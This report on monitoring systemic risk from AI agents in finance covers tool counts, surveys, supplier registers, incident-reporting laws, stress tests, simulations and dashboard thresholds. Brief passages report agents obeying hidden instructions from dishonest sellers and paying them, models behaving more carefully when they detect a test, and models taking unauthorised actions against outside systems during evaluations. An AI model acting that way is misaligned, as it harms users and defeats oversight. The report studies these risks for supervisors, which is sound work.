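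The largest public count of what agents can do comes from Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or take an action, then matched each one to an American database of occupations to roughly estimate how much harm a mistake could do.

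Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of downloads. Over the 16 months, action tools' share of usage rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. Stein used the financial tools as the worked example in a trial monitoring project with British financial authorities.

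Tools may appear in public well before most people can use them. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. One example is not enough to judge how reliable this kind of early warning is, but a supervisor could watch for new payment tools in the same way with little effort.

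The main limitation is that Stein measured usage by downloads, and download counts were available for only 42,498 of the tools, about a quarter. A download doesn't show whether an agent ever used the tool. One business might download a tool once and use it a million times, while another's software might download it every night and hardly use it. The data also leave out companies' private tools, and they don't show everything agents do with general-purpose tools. For example, an agent that controls a web browser can pay through a bank's website without any payment tool.

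For the four measures, the count would be most useful for finding a common dependency that provider shares don't show. If most of the payment agents downloaded the same tool for looking up bank details, one fault in it could mislead agents on all three models.

### Surveys

Supervisors can use surveys to ask exactly what they want to know, but the results depend heavily on which firms reply. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey in which 21 per cent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI in early 2025, and a Bank of England figure of around 75 per cent for financial firms. Both figures could be right for the firms they describe, because the first included property companies and larger firms adopt AI much more often than small ones.

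Surveys of agents have the same problem. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52 per cent of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, made up of 23 per cent who were scaling it up or had reached a more advanced stage and 29 per cent who were running pilots. The total is a poor measure of how much work agents do, since a bank with one trial and a bank with thousands of working agents both count as adopters.

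The mix of firms also affects the overall adoption rate. Young technology-based firms made up 203 of the 352 industry respondents, and 57 per cent of them were adopting agents, compared with 45 per cent of traditional institutions. If nine in ten respondents had been traditional institutions, the overall rate would have been about 46 per cent.

Uneven response rates can distort a concentration measure much more. If 60 per cent of the businesses on model 1 answered a voluntary survey but only 30 per cent of the others did, the supervisor would receive 270 answers from model 1, 90 from model 2 and 75 from model 3. Model 1's share would appear to be 62 per cent instead of 45, and the HHI would be about 4,580 instead of 3,550. The supervisor could correct this by giving more weight to answers from groups with lower response rates, but only if it knew how many businesses use each model.

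Even when every firm responds to a survey, the answers can be hard to compare because firms define terms differently. Financial Stability Board members reported that some firms call a bought model "third-party" after adapting it, while others call it "internally developed". Surveys also miss agents that work for people outside the surveyed firms. According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, consumers will soon have agents acting for them, and no survey of banks would count those properly.

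### Registers of suppliers

A register lists each firm's suppliers and what they support, so the supervisor can add up firms' dependence on each supplier without relying on a sample. The most developed one comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, and national authorities collect the registers every year. For services that support critical functions, the register also records how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether the firm has an exit plan. This is most of the data needed to estimate how many critical services would still be down when the permitted time runs out.

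Collecting good data takes practice. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed all 116 quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The EU used the first full set of registers to designate 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, which gave European authorities direct oversight of them. The list included Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

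Britain had still not used its similar powers in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The article reports that MPs criticised the finance ministry that month for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under these powers before the end of the year. Until a supplier is designated, regulators must learn about it mostly through its customers.

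A register can go out of date soon after filing. If model 1's share of the payment agents rises by one percentage point a month, a yearly register can be off by 12 points, or 120 businesses, by the next filing. Requiring firms to report a change of model within a month would reduce the error to about ten businesses. Businesses would also have to name the model and cloud behind any product they buy. If 300 of them listed only the software company that sold them the agent, the register would omit their most important dependency.

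### What incident-reporting laws would supply

Incident reports show what happened when something failed, including its length and cause. Several laws already require them or soon will:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | Major technology incidents | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours of noticing it; update within 72 hours; final report a month later | In force since January 2025 |
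| AI Act (EU), high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Deaths, serious harm, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Due with the postponed high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
| AI Act (EU), most capable general models | Model developers | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code of practice | In force since August 2025 |
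| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of the largest models | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

DORA would supply the most data for the four measures. Its reports cover how long a service was down, and a supervisor who received five in one afternoon that all named the same cloud provider would have good evidence of a joint outage. Firms must also add up repeated small incidents with the same apparent cause, which partly addresses the concern that impact tolerances don't account for how often incidents happen.

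The other laws target severe harm from powerful models and would provide little data on ordinary failures. If model 1 went down from noon until 14:00 and payments ran late for five hours, the model's provider would probably have nothing to report under any of them. The 450 businesses would not report under DORA because they are not financial firms, and a bank would report only if its own services suffered. Cloud A might report a serious failure to a cybersecurity authority under NIS2, a separate EU law that covers cloud companies, but the payments supervisor would have to ask that authority for the report.

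A cascade is even less likely to appear in incident reports. If seven agents copy a wrong account number from one another, each business sees one mistaken payment, and none of the laws requires it to report where its agent got the number. Even if every business filed a report, the database could contain seven entries with nothing linking them.

Responsibility for reporting is also in dispute. In the Cambridge survey, 38 per cent of regulators said the regulated institution should be accountable for AI in finance, their most common answer, but only 18 per cent of industry respondents and 16 per cent of AI vendors agreed. Most laws require one party to report, which may not be the one with the information. For example, a business knows its payments are late, but only the provider knows how many other customers have the same fault.

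Reporting thresholds also change what the numbers mean. One of DORA's tests for a major incident is more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions. Suppose outages last 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to end in any given minute, however long they have lasted. A supervisor told only of those over two hours would learn of 1.8 per cent of outages, with an average length of two and a half hours. If the true average rose to 40 minutes, the average reported length would increase by only ten minutes, but the number of reports would be 2.7 times as high. The supervisor should therefore watch the number of reports more closely than their average length.

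### The missing denominator

Even a complete set of incident reports gives only the number of failures. To calculate a failure rate, the supervisor must divide that number by how much the agents did, and hardly anyone counts that. If reports of wrong payments rise from 40 one year to 80 the next, while the number of payments agents make rises from 2 million to 8 million, the failure rate falls from 20 per million to 10 even though the reports have doubled.

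The right denominator for a failure rate depends on the type of failure. For wrong payments it is the number of payments, and for outages it is the number of agents multiplied by the hours they were meant to work. Counting agents alone is increasingly misleading because an agent can create helpers that exist for only a few minutes. A business might run one agent in the morning and 200 by noon without changing what it does.

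Some measures, such as the length of an outage, don't require the total number of agents. Neither does the estimate of the reproduction number, which compares starting failures with all failures. The supervisor can also compare providers using only their shares of agents and mistakes. If model 3 serves 25 per cent of agents but causes half of the reported mistakes, its agents report mistakes three times as often as the others, whether there are 1,000 agents or 100,000. But the average correlation depends on both the number of agents and their failure rate, so it cannot be estimated from incident reports alone.

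Agents' payments are easier to count than most of their other actions because every payment passes through a bank. If each payment instruction were labelled as coming from a person or an agent, banks could count the agents' payments every day. There is no equivalent place to count the code changes agents make or the emails they send.

### Agent identifiers and activity logs

In 2024 Alan Chan and other researchers proposed making agents visible through identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs of agents' actions. An identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its requests. It could identify the business that runs the agent, the model behind it and someone to contact when it misbehaves.

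For the payment ecosystem, one short row per payment would be enough for most purposes:

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Identifier of the agent and its business | Counting agents and payments |
| Model version and cloud region | Provider shares, and tracing joint outages to a shared supplier |
| Time of the attempt and its result | Failure rates, correlations and how late payments were |
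| Source of the bank details, including the identifier of any agent that supplied them | Telling a cascade from a shared cause |

At 1,000 payments an hour, this is little data. Each business could keep its own logs until an incident occurs, while the supervisor receives only hourly totals. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which must record events automatically. Companies must generally keep those logs for at least six months. An agent that pays invoices would not usually count as high-risk, so the logging requirement would have to come from a separate rule or from the business's contract with its bank.

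Identifiers work only if agents cannot easily drop or copy them. An agent that clicks through a bank's website looks like a person, and one that uses a stolen identifier looks like another business. A bank could refuse automated instructions that lack a valid digital signature. Most honest businesses would then identify their agents, but careless ones might switch to agents that use the website through a browser. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove logging.

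Model providers and cloud companies could fill some of the gaps, since they see every request to their systems and could report errors minute by minute. Their records would not show whether a payment arrived, and a provider may not know which business sent a request that came through a reseller. Records also help only if someone examines them in time. OpenAI did not examine its records in time when its agents began exchanging messages in July 2026.

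### Confidentiality and the burden of reporting

Businesses have good reasons to keep these data private. A log of payments reveals suppliers and prices, and a list of critical services without a fallback would help an attacker choose a target. Aggregate figures can also reveal private data. If the supervisor published only the HHI of 3,550 for the three models, the provider of model 1 could subtract the square of its own 45 per cent share, 2,025, and work out that its rivals have 30 and 25 per cent. The supervisor should therefore decide openly which shares to publish, since an index may not hide them. It can protect the rest of the data by collecting counts and times without names or amounts.

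The time spent on reporting is easier to reduce. If each of the 1,000 businesses spent ten minutes a month on a form, the monthly total would be about 167 hours. Three model providers and two cloud companies could supply much of the information on concentration and outages in five reports. Only the businesses know which payments cannot wait and whether their fallbacks work, so their form could focus on those two points.

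### Under-reporting and near misses

A business that reports a mistake may face angry suppliers, a lawsuit or an inspection, while one that stays silent usually loses nothing. The Financial Stability Board found that firms may hesitate to disclose details in public settings, and that those relying on AI for their business model may be less willing to explain how they use it. Fines for not reporting help only if the supervisor can detect unreported mistakes, so the supervisor needs a second source to compare with the reports.

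Comparing two overlapping lists gives a rough estimate of how many cases are missing. For example, businesses might report 120 wrong payments in a year, while banks record 200 requests to recall a wrong payment, and 60 payments appear on both lists. The banks' list then contains half of the payments businesses reported. If it also contains half of all wrong payments, the true total is about 400, and businesses reported only 30 per cent of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a payment more likely to appear on the other. Large mistakes are probably more likely to appear on both, in which case the true total is above 400.

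Near misses, mistakes that someone caught in time, are far more common than harmful failures and less embarrassing to report. Suppose the agents prepare 40 wrong payments a month and staff stop 38 of them. If wrong payments doubled to 80 and staff caught the same proportion, four would get through instead of two. That could easily be chance, since four or more would get through in about one month in seven even if nothing had changed. But the rise in near misses from 38 to 76 would almost certainly reflect a real change.

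American aviation offers a model for collecting these reports. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have sent confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation and removes identifying details before sharing the information. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. For the payment agents, a body with no power to punish could collect reports in the same way and pass anonymous summaries to the supervisor.

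Businesses can also log many near misses automatically, including every payment that a person refused to approve, every wrong account number that an agent received and rejected, and every transfer that a bank recalled before the money moved. The supervisor would also need the number of payments that staff checked, because doubling the checks could double the near misses recorded without any change in the agents. Voluntary reports lack such a count, and a rise in them may only mean that businesses have come to trust the reporting system. The supervisor should therefore use the reports to learn what kinds of mistakes occur and the logs to measure how often they occur.

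## Testing the limits with scenarios and simulations

Even with good records, a supervisor would see too few large failures to learn much from them. In the payment ecosystem, half the agents would be down on the same day about once every 14 months. To estimate how often such days occur to within 50 per cent, the supervisor would have to see about 16 of them, which would take almost 19 years. The businesses would have changed models many times by then, so most of the record would describe agents no longer in use.

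A scenario test lets a supervisor study a failure without waiting for a real one. The supervisor assumes that the failure has happened and works through the consequences with the people who would have to deal with it. The test doesn't measure how likely the failure is, but an impact tolerance doesn't depend on likelihood either.

### How a test works

1. Choose a severe but plausible shock. Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025), in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, a letter from two Bank of England directors, list factors that make a scenario harder. They include a longer disruption, a start close to a deadline, the failure of the first backup, and unrelated bad news that makes people nervous. Testers can vary these without repeating the whole exercise.
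2. Trace who depends on what. The supervisor uses its register of suppliers to work out which agents would stop before anyone reacts.
3. Let the participants respond. Businesses, banks and providers decide what to do with only the information they would have at the time. Nobody tells them at noon that the model will be back at 14:00.
4. Compare the result with the tolerance. For the payment agents, this means counting the payments that miss the 18:00 deadline.
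5. Record what broke. The supervisor lists every fallback or assumption that failed and who will repair it, then repeats that part of the test.

People who design stress tests tend to choose shocks they have already thought about. In a reverse stress test, the supervisor instead starts with an unacceptable outcome and looks for events that could cause it. The Financial Policy Committee ran one on British banks in August 2020, according to the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's medium-term priorities (2023–2026)*.

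For the payment ecosystem, the unacceptable outcome could be that 200 of the 300 businesses with critical payments miss the deadline. The worst single failure, losing cloud A, stops only 130 of them. But if cloud A failed and the agents that moved to model 3 overloaded it, all 300 would stop. A supervisor who tested one failure at a time would not find this.

### What the Bank of England learned about its own limit

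The Bank of England has used tests like this to examine the FPC's end-of-day limit for payments. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a desktop exercise on retail payments that had no pass mark. In the scenario, a criminal with help from an insider changed payees' details at two firms at once, and staff discovered the attack outside business hours. The firms had to assume that their defences had failed, so the test covered only their response and recovery.

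The exercise supported the FPC's view that meeting the deadline can do more harm than missing it. It also showed that a bank may be unable to restore its payments until an outside system recovers. In March 2023 the FPC revised its tolerance to allow for both situations.

Businesses that use AI agents would often be in the second situation, because they cannot repair model 1 themselves. If a provider's failure always excused late payments, the limit would rarely matter, so a business using model 1 should still have to show that it has a working fallback.

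The 2024 test covered wholesale transactions, which take place between financial firms. Banks took part voluntarily, and representatives of insurers and building societies played the banks' customers. Participants considered a suspected attack on settlement records, a confirmed one and a longer one. Mackinnon and Benjamin found that participants were good at modelling scenarios, but most did not have a mature understanding of the FPC's tolerance, three years after the committee set it. Some chose to process nothing during the disruption, partly because any transactions they processed would be harder to match with their records afterwards.

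A firm that suspects an attack may cut its links to other firms to stop the attack from spreading, but this also stops its payments and rules out some workarounds. In the finding most relevant to the limit, participants acknowledged that getting outside confirmation that it was safe to reconnect might take longer than the tolerance allows.

Either the limit is too strict or the checks are too slow. Mackinnon and Benjamin kept the limit and pointed to industry work on better ways to reconnect. That seems like the right first response because firms would have less reason to improve if regulators relaxed a limit whenever firms could not meet it. But the letter contains no figures on how many firms would be late or by how long, so outsiders cannot judge whether better procedures would be enough.

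The Bank has since renamed the exercise and widened it beyond payments. The 2026 round began in April and covers the failure of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, with findings due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Unregulated companies can join as observers and advisers, so the Bank could involve model providers without new legal powers.

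### When everyone acts on their plans at once

Reviewing each firm's plan separately can miss what happens when all of them act together. The Bank of England studied this in its first system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, in which about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms responded to a sudden hypothetical market shock. A&O Shearman's *Bank of England System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise* explains that the Bank looked at the effect on important UK markets rather than the resilience of each firm. The Bank found that some investors were counting on banks for more short-term funding than the banks would have provided.

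The loss of model 1 could expose a similar mismatch if 240 of its businesses planned to move to model 2, which had room for only 130. In a joint exercise, the supervisor would tell the businesses that 110 of them would not fit and ask them to respond again. Some might decide to move at the first sign of trouble, which would fill model 2 sooner and could leave out businesses with more urgent payments.

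Some of the responses in a test have to come from the agents themselves. Bank managers can explain in a workshop what they would do, but the owner of a payment agent may not know how it would react if its model returned errors or another agent sent it an odd request.

### Three tests for the payment ecosystem

| Test | Measure it exercises | Limit to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 is withdrawn for a day | Concentration and outage duration | Payments leave by 18:00 |
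| An update makes agents on model 1 repeat an error | Correlated failure | A maximum number of wrong payments |
| A false account number spreads between agents | Cascade size | A maximum number of wrong payments and saved records |

A provider might withdraw a model for a day after finding a security flaw. If payments start arriving at 9:00, the 450 businesses on model 1 would have 3,600 to send that day. Their staff could send 810 by hand, and the rest would depend on fallbacks. According to the businesses' plans, 60 of the 90 critical businesses on model 1 could switch in time, and the other 30 would still be stopped at the end of the day.

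To check this, the supervisor could ask the 60 to send an hour of real payments through their fallbacks. If 15 failed, for instance because a password had expired, the number stopped would rise from 30 to 45. A test during a quiet hour would not show whether the other models could handle everyone at once, so their providers should also run artificial traffic at the expected volume.

A flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike started a worldwide IT outage in July 2024 (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024, *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*). To test the payment agents, the supervisor could plant errors in 2 per cent of model 1's payments in an isolated copy of the system. The errors should be ones model 1 has actually made, because another model might detect invented ones more easily.

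At 450 payments an hour, model 1's agents would make nine wrong payments an hour. If staff check one payment in 20, as before, they will find the first error after an average of 20 wrong payments, or a little over two hours. If another AI model checks the same share and misses 60 per cent of the errors in the payments it checks, the average rises to 50 wrong payments, or about five and a half hours. The agents would exceed a limit of 40 wrong payments in about 13 per cent of tests when staff do the checking and in about 45 per cent when the AI model does. A single test that stays within the limit is therefore weak evidence, and the supervisor should repeat the test many times.

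The supervisor should also measure how long it takes to confirm that the corrected model is safe, because a fault that takes an hour to fix can still keep the service off for days, as in the Bank's 2024 test.

To test how errors spread, the supervisor could invent a supplier and, with the businesses' consent, send each a £1 invoice. It would plant a wrong account number for this supplier in one agent's records and count how many other agents used it. Both the right and the wrong account would belong to the supervisor, so nobody would lose money.

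Some tests have to start with the ten agents that keep lists of bank details. With the spreading rates used earlier, an error planted in an ordinary agent would spread no further in almost nine tests out of ten. If the supervisor ran ten such tests, there would be about an 80 per cent chance that no error reached a list agent, and the supervisor might conclude that errors hardly spread.

### Simulating a population of agents

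A supervisor can test rarer and more dangerous events on simulated agents. Researchers have built several large simulations since 2025, though not for this purpose. In Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses. The shopping agents often accepted the first offer they received, so a quick reply helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. When dishonest sellers hid instructions in their messages, agents running on some models sent them every payment, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

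AgentSociety (2025), from Tsinghua University, was much larger, with more than 10,000 agents and about five million interactions. It simulated the spread of inflammatory messages and the effects of a hurricane, among other things, and reported that the results matched real-world findings. This match is encouraging but not decisive, because those findings may have been in the underlying model's training data.

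In a 2025 study, Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a classic laboratory experiment on whether traders follow the crowd. The models relied on their own information more than human participants had, which suggests that AI could make herding less common. But when the instructions explicitly guided the models towards maximising profit, they followed the crowd when it was profitable. The results of such simulations can therefore depend on the instructions, and a supervisor who tried only one set could be misled.

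Results can also depend on the model, as they did in the Microsoft market, and on its version. The supervisor should run each test with the models that the businesses use and several versions of the instructions, then publish the whole range of results. It should also repeat the tests after major updates.

Using one model for every simulated agent may make their errors so correlated that 1,000 agents provide little more evidence than one or two, as in Begin and colleagues' prediction markets. The agents would also fail together more often than a real population running on three models, so the supervisor could mistake a feature of the simulation for a feature of the ecosystem. If the same model also plays the suppliers or invents the false invoices, it may never produce the deceptions it is worst at detecting.

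Models can also sometimes tell that they are in a test, and may then behave more carefully than they would with real money.

The best check on a simulation is whether it can reproduce a real event. After a half-hour outage of model 1, the supervisor could simulate that outage and compare the predicted number of late payments with the actual number. If the simulation gets a half-hour outage wrong, nobody should trust its prediction for a full-day outage. Accurate predictions for small events would still not prove that it works for large ones, because staff and backup models may cope with small events but not large ones.

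Testing agents can itself be dangerous. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute led models to take unauthorised actions against outside systems. A simulated payment system should therefore have no working bank passwords and no open connection to the internet.

### Official plans for AI stress tests

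In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for doing too little, noting that neither ran stress tests specifically for AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It urged both to start running them, so that firms would be prepared for market shocks caused by automated systems (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026).

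Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. She wrote that the Bank was analysing how AI might affect the economy and markets, and working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to learn when AI trading agents might herd, and whether changing their goals could prevent it. She gave no results or completion date for the simulations.

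By November the Bank had decided to include a scenario about frontier AI, the most capable models available, in its 2027 operational test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A separate exercise in December 2026 will test how the financial authorities coordinate when several incidents involving frontier AI happen at once. In October, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.

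A test of how firms' reactions to AI affect one another is further off. The Bank of England is considering AI-related turmoil as one option for its next system-wide exploratory scenario but has not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current system-wide exercise, which covers private markets and should end in 2027, includes AI only as a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to the technology's development.

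International plans focus on cyber-attacks. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors approved joint exercises on how financial authorities would respond to AI-driven attacks. Officials will use the results to revise their crisis manuals, and private firms may take part in some scenarios, according to the Swedish article *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* in Realtid. One scenario may be an attack on AI infrastructure itself, according to *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026) on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

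These exercises mostly treat AI as a weapon for attackers or a source of market losses. But many payment agents could fail together without an attack or market losses, for instance after a faulty model update. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the FPC warned that recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control, individually and in groups. Depending on how the Bank writes the scenario, the 2027 test could cover a joint failure. For example, the Bank could require firms to assume that every agent on one widely used model starts making the same mistake, and ask how they would notice.

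## Choosing thresholds and deciding what happens when one is crossed

The supervisor's register and tests show that 130 of the 300 critical businesses could not pay by 18:00 if cloud A failed, but not whether 130 is too many. Bank regulators could use past crises to set limits for the credit-to-GDP gap, but the payment ecosystem has no past crises, so its supervisor needs another way to choose a limit.

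### Four ways to pick a number

One way to choose thresholds is to work back from the harm that the impact tolerance allows. Suppose banks keep emergency desks that can send urgent payments by hand for 100 businesses on a normal day and 60 on payday, when the desks are busier. If a failure stops more than 100 of the 300 critical businesses, some wages will be late whatever the date, so the red threshold is 33 per cent. The amber threshold is 20 per cent, because a failure that stops more than 60 businesses would make some wages late if it happened on payday. Cloud A, at 43 per cent, and model 3, at 40 per cent, are already above the red threshold.

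Anyone can trace these thresholds to a harm and dispute a particular step. But every step is an assumption, and the thresholds are only as reliable as the weakest assumption. If the desks could serve 140 businesses, for example, the red threshold would be 47 per cent and cloud A would be rated amber instead of red.

The supervisor could instead borrow a standard from another field. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. The payment ecosystem's models have an HHI of 3,550, and it would need at least six equal providers to get below 1,800. But six equal models all running on cloud A would also be below the threshold, even though one fault could stop every agent. The threshold is meant for judging the effect of mergers on competition rather than the stability of a system. The authorities have also changed the threshold, which was 2,500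 in the 2010 guidelines.

A rule from electricity supply fits better because it limits how often a whole system falls short. Grid planners in North America commonly aim for enough generating capacity that supply fails to meet demand on no more than one day in ten years. In the payment ecosystem, half the agents would be down about once every 14 months, more than eight times as often as the grid standard allows. Even if cloud A never failed, this would still happen about once every nine years.

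A borrowed standard is easier to defend because outsiders will recognise it, but it comes with no evidence that it suits the new use. The grid rule began as a rule of thumb, and planners have read it both as one shortage in ten years and as 24 hours of shortage in ten years. It also doesn't cover fallen lines and other local faults, which cause most power cuts.

When nobody knows what level is safe, the supervisor can use the current level as a baseline and watch for change. Suppose the three models' error rates and the mix of invoices are the same as in the earlier handwriting example. Agents on at least two of the models would then misread the same invoice 3.7 per cent of the time in tests. If the supervisor tests 1,000 invoices a quarter and uses last year's average as the baseline, chance alone would push the figure above 5 per cent in only about one quarter in 40. The supervisor could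 reasonably set the amber threshold at 5 per cent and the red threshold at twice the baseline.

This method needs no theory of harm, but it treats current conditions as acceptable, so it would have rated cloud A acceptable at 43 per cent. It can also miss slow growth if the baseline moves, just as the credit gap's trend would hide a steady rise in model 1's share.

The last option is to ask experts. A fleet of agents may have had one fleet-wide failure or none, so the most important number is also the hardest to estimate. For the rarest events, Nagaraj and Lee recommend combining expert estimates and deliberately severe assumptions with checks on how much the conclusions change when the numbers do.

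Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that cloud A fails for a full day next year. Five say 1 per cent, four say 5 per cent and one says 40 per cent. The median is 3 per cent and the mean is 6.5 per cent, more than twice as high. Before choosing between them, the supervisor should find out what the expert who said 40 per cent knows. Experts also tend to be too confident, and many of those who know cloud A best will have worked there. Including questions with known answers shows whose estimates deserve more weight.

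The supervisor can use a different method to set the threshold for each measure. Working back from harm is best when it requires few assumptions, because it is the only method that gives a reason why crossing the threshold matters.

### The score for systemically important banks

A supervisor with several measures must decide whether to combine them into a single score. A dashboard shows each measure separately and leaves people to judge overall stability. A single score is easier to publish and to tie consequences to, and it stops officials from picking whichever measure suits them.

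The Basel Committee uses a single score to decide which banks matter most to the world's financial system. The score has five categories, each worth 20 per cent: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes for the bank's services, and complexity. For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 2 per cent of the sample's cross-border claims, for example, gets 200 points for that indicator.

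A bank that scores 300 for size, 100 for cross-border activity, 150 for interconnectedness, 50 for substitutes and 100 for complexity has an average of 140. The cut-off is 130, so it must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises in steps as the score increases. Supervisors can also use judgement to add a bank that scores below the cut-off.

The score works fairly well because banks report most of its indicators as amounts of money and because it only has to rank banks so that the extra capital requirement falls on the most important ones. It cannot show whether the system as a whole is becoming more dangerous, because each indicator is a bank's share of a total. If every bank doubled its cross-border lending, for example, no score would change.

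Averaging also allows a low figure in one category to offset a high one in another. The equal weights are a convention. The committee caps the substitutes category at 500 points because that category influenced some banks' scores more than intended. For payment agents, the harm from a failure depends largely on whether substitutes exist, so the same cap could hide the most dangerous supplier.

### The AI Monoculture Index

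The AI Monoculture Index, proposed in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, multiplies its ingredients instead of averaging them:

index = φ × ρ × β

Here φ is the share of financial institutions that use AI, and ρ measures how much of the error in AI traders' information is common to all of them. The last factor, β, is the strength of the feedback from prices to real values. If investors push a company's share price too low, lenders may charge the company more, which reduces its real value. A β of 0.28 means that 28 per cent of the gap between price and real value passes into the real value in the next period.

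The paper estimates φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, which gives an index of about 0.12. The underlying model assumes that traders' orders and market prices respond linearly to new information, and that competing dealers set prices to break even.

The index omits price impact, which is how far an order moves the price. In the model, risk depends on φρβ divided by price impact. The paper puts this ratio between 0.15 and 0.35, which implies that losses in extreme events are 18 to 54 per cent larger than without AI. The index is 0.12 at both ends of this range. The model also predicts that price impact falls as more institutions adopt AI, so the risk would grow faster than the index.

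A product is also very sensitive to error in its worst-measured factor. If one factor is 50 per cent too high, so is the product, whereas the same error in one of five equal category scores makes their average only 10 per cent too high. The paper describes β as its least directly identified parameter, because the method cannot separate feedback from slow learning by investors. If half of the measured β were slow learning, the true index would be 0.06.

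Such errors can make the index move in the wrong direction. Suppose φ rises from 0.70 to 0.77 while the estimate of β drops from 0.28 to 0.24, which is within its usual margin of error. The index falls from 0.118 to 0.111, even though more institutions now use AI and perhaps nothing else has changed.

The definition of ρ can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* calls it the correlation of AI signals, but under the paper's formula, with equal amounts of shared and individual noise, the correlation between two traders' errors is ρ squared. A ρ of 0.60 therefore means a correlation of 0.36. A supervisor who measured the correlation directly and entered 0.36 as ρ in the index would get 0.07 instead of 0.12. The same mistake would affect the paper's tentative cap, which limits ρ to 0.5 for systemically important institutions.

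The index would be zero for the payment agents because their payments do not move market prices, which makes β zero. That is correct for the model, which describes amplified price swings, but it would be a poor guide to an ecosystem in which one fault can stop 450 agents. An index should multiply its factors only when the risk disappears if any one of them is zero.

### A dashboard for the payment ecosystem

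Since the payment measures describe different kinds of failure and have no common unit, a dashboard suits them better than a score:

| Measure | Now | Amber | Red | Reason for the thresholds | Response now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical businesses still stopped at 18:00 if the worst supplier fails | 43% (cloud A) | 20% | 33% | Emergency desks can serve 60 businesses on payday and 100 on a normal day | Red: require tested fallbacks, with room for them |
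| Expected time between days with at least 500 agents down | 14 months | 10 years | 1 year | Amber copies the grid rule; red is the most that bank staff say they could cope with | Amber: joint exercise on the loss of cloud A |
| Invoices that agents on at least two models misread | 3.7% | 5% | 7.4% | Last year's level, plus an allowance for chance; then double that level | Green: keep testing each quarter |
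| Longest outage this quarter, as a share of the length the tolerance allowed | 65% | 50% | 100% | The limit is half as long on payday; beyond 100%, payments miss the deadline | Amber: rehearse the same outage on payday |
| Reproduction number | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.86 | A limit of 0.80, with a margin of error of 0.06 either way | Amber: monthly estimates, and tests that start at the list agents |

The outage figure comes from the two-hour stoppage at noon, when the limit was 3.1 hours. No payment missed the deadline that day, but on payday the limit would have been about 1.5 hours, and some payments would have been late.

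The limit for the reproduction number comes from the simple branching model. With 200 starting failures a year, a cascade of at least 100 agents would occur about once every three and a half years at 0.80, but three or four times a year at 0.90. Amber means the true value could be above the limit, and red means it almost certainly is. A supervisor who worried more about missed warnings than false alarms could make 0.74 the red threshold.

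People still have to interpret the dashboard, partly because tracking several measures produces more false alarms than tracking one. If each of five measures had a one in 20 chance of a false amber in any quarter, and the errors were independent, about 23% of quarters would have at least one false amber. The response to an amber reading should therefore take little effort.

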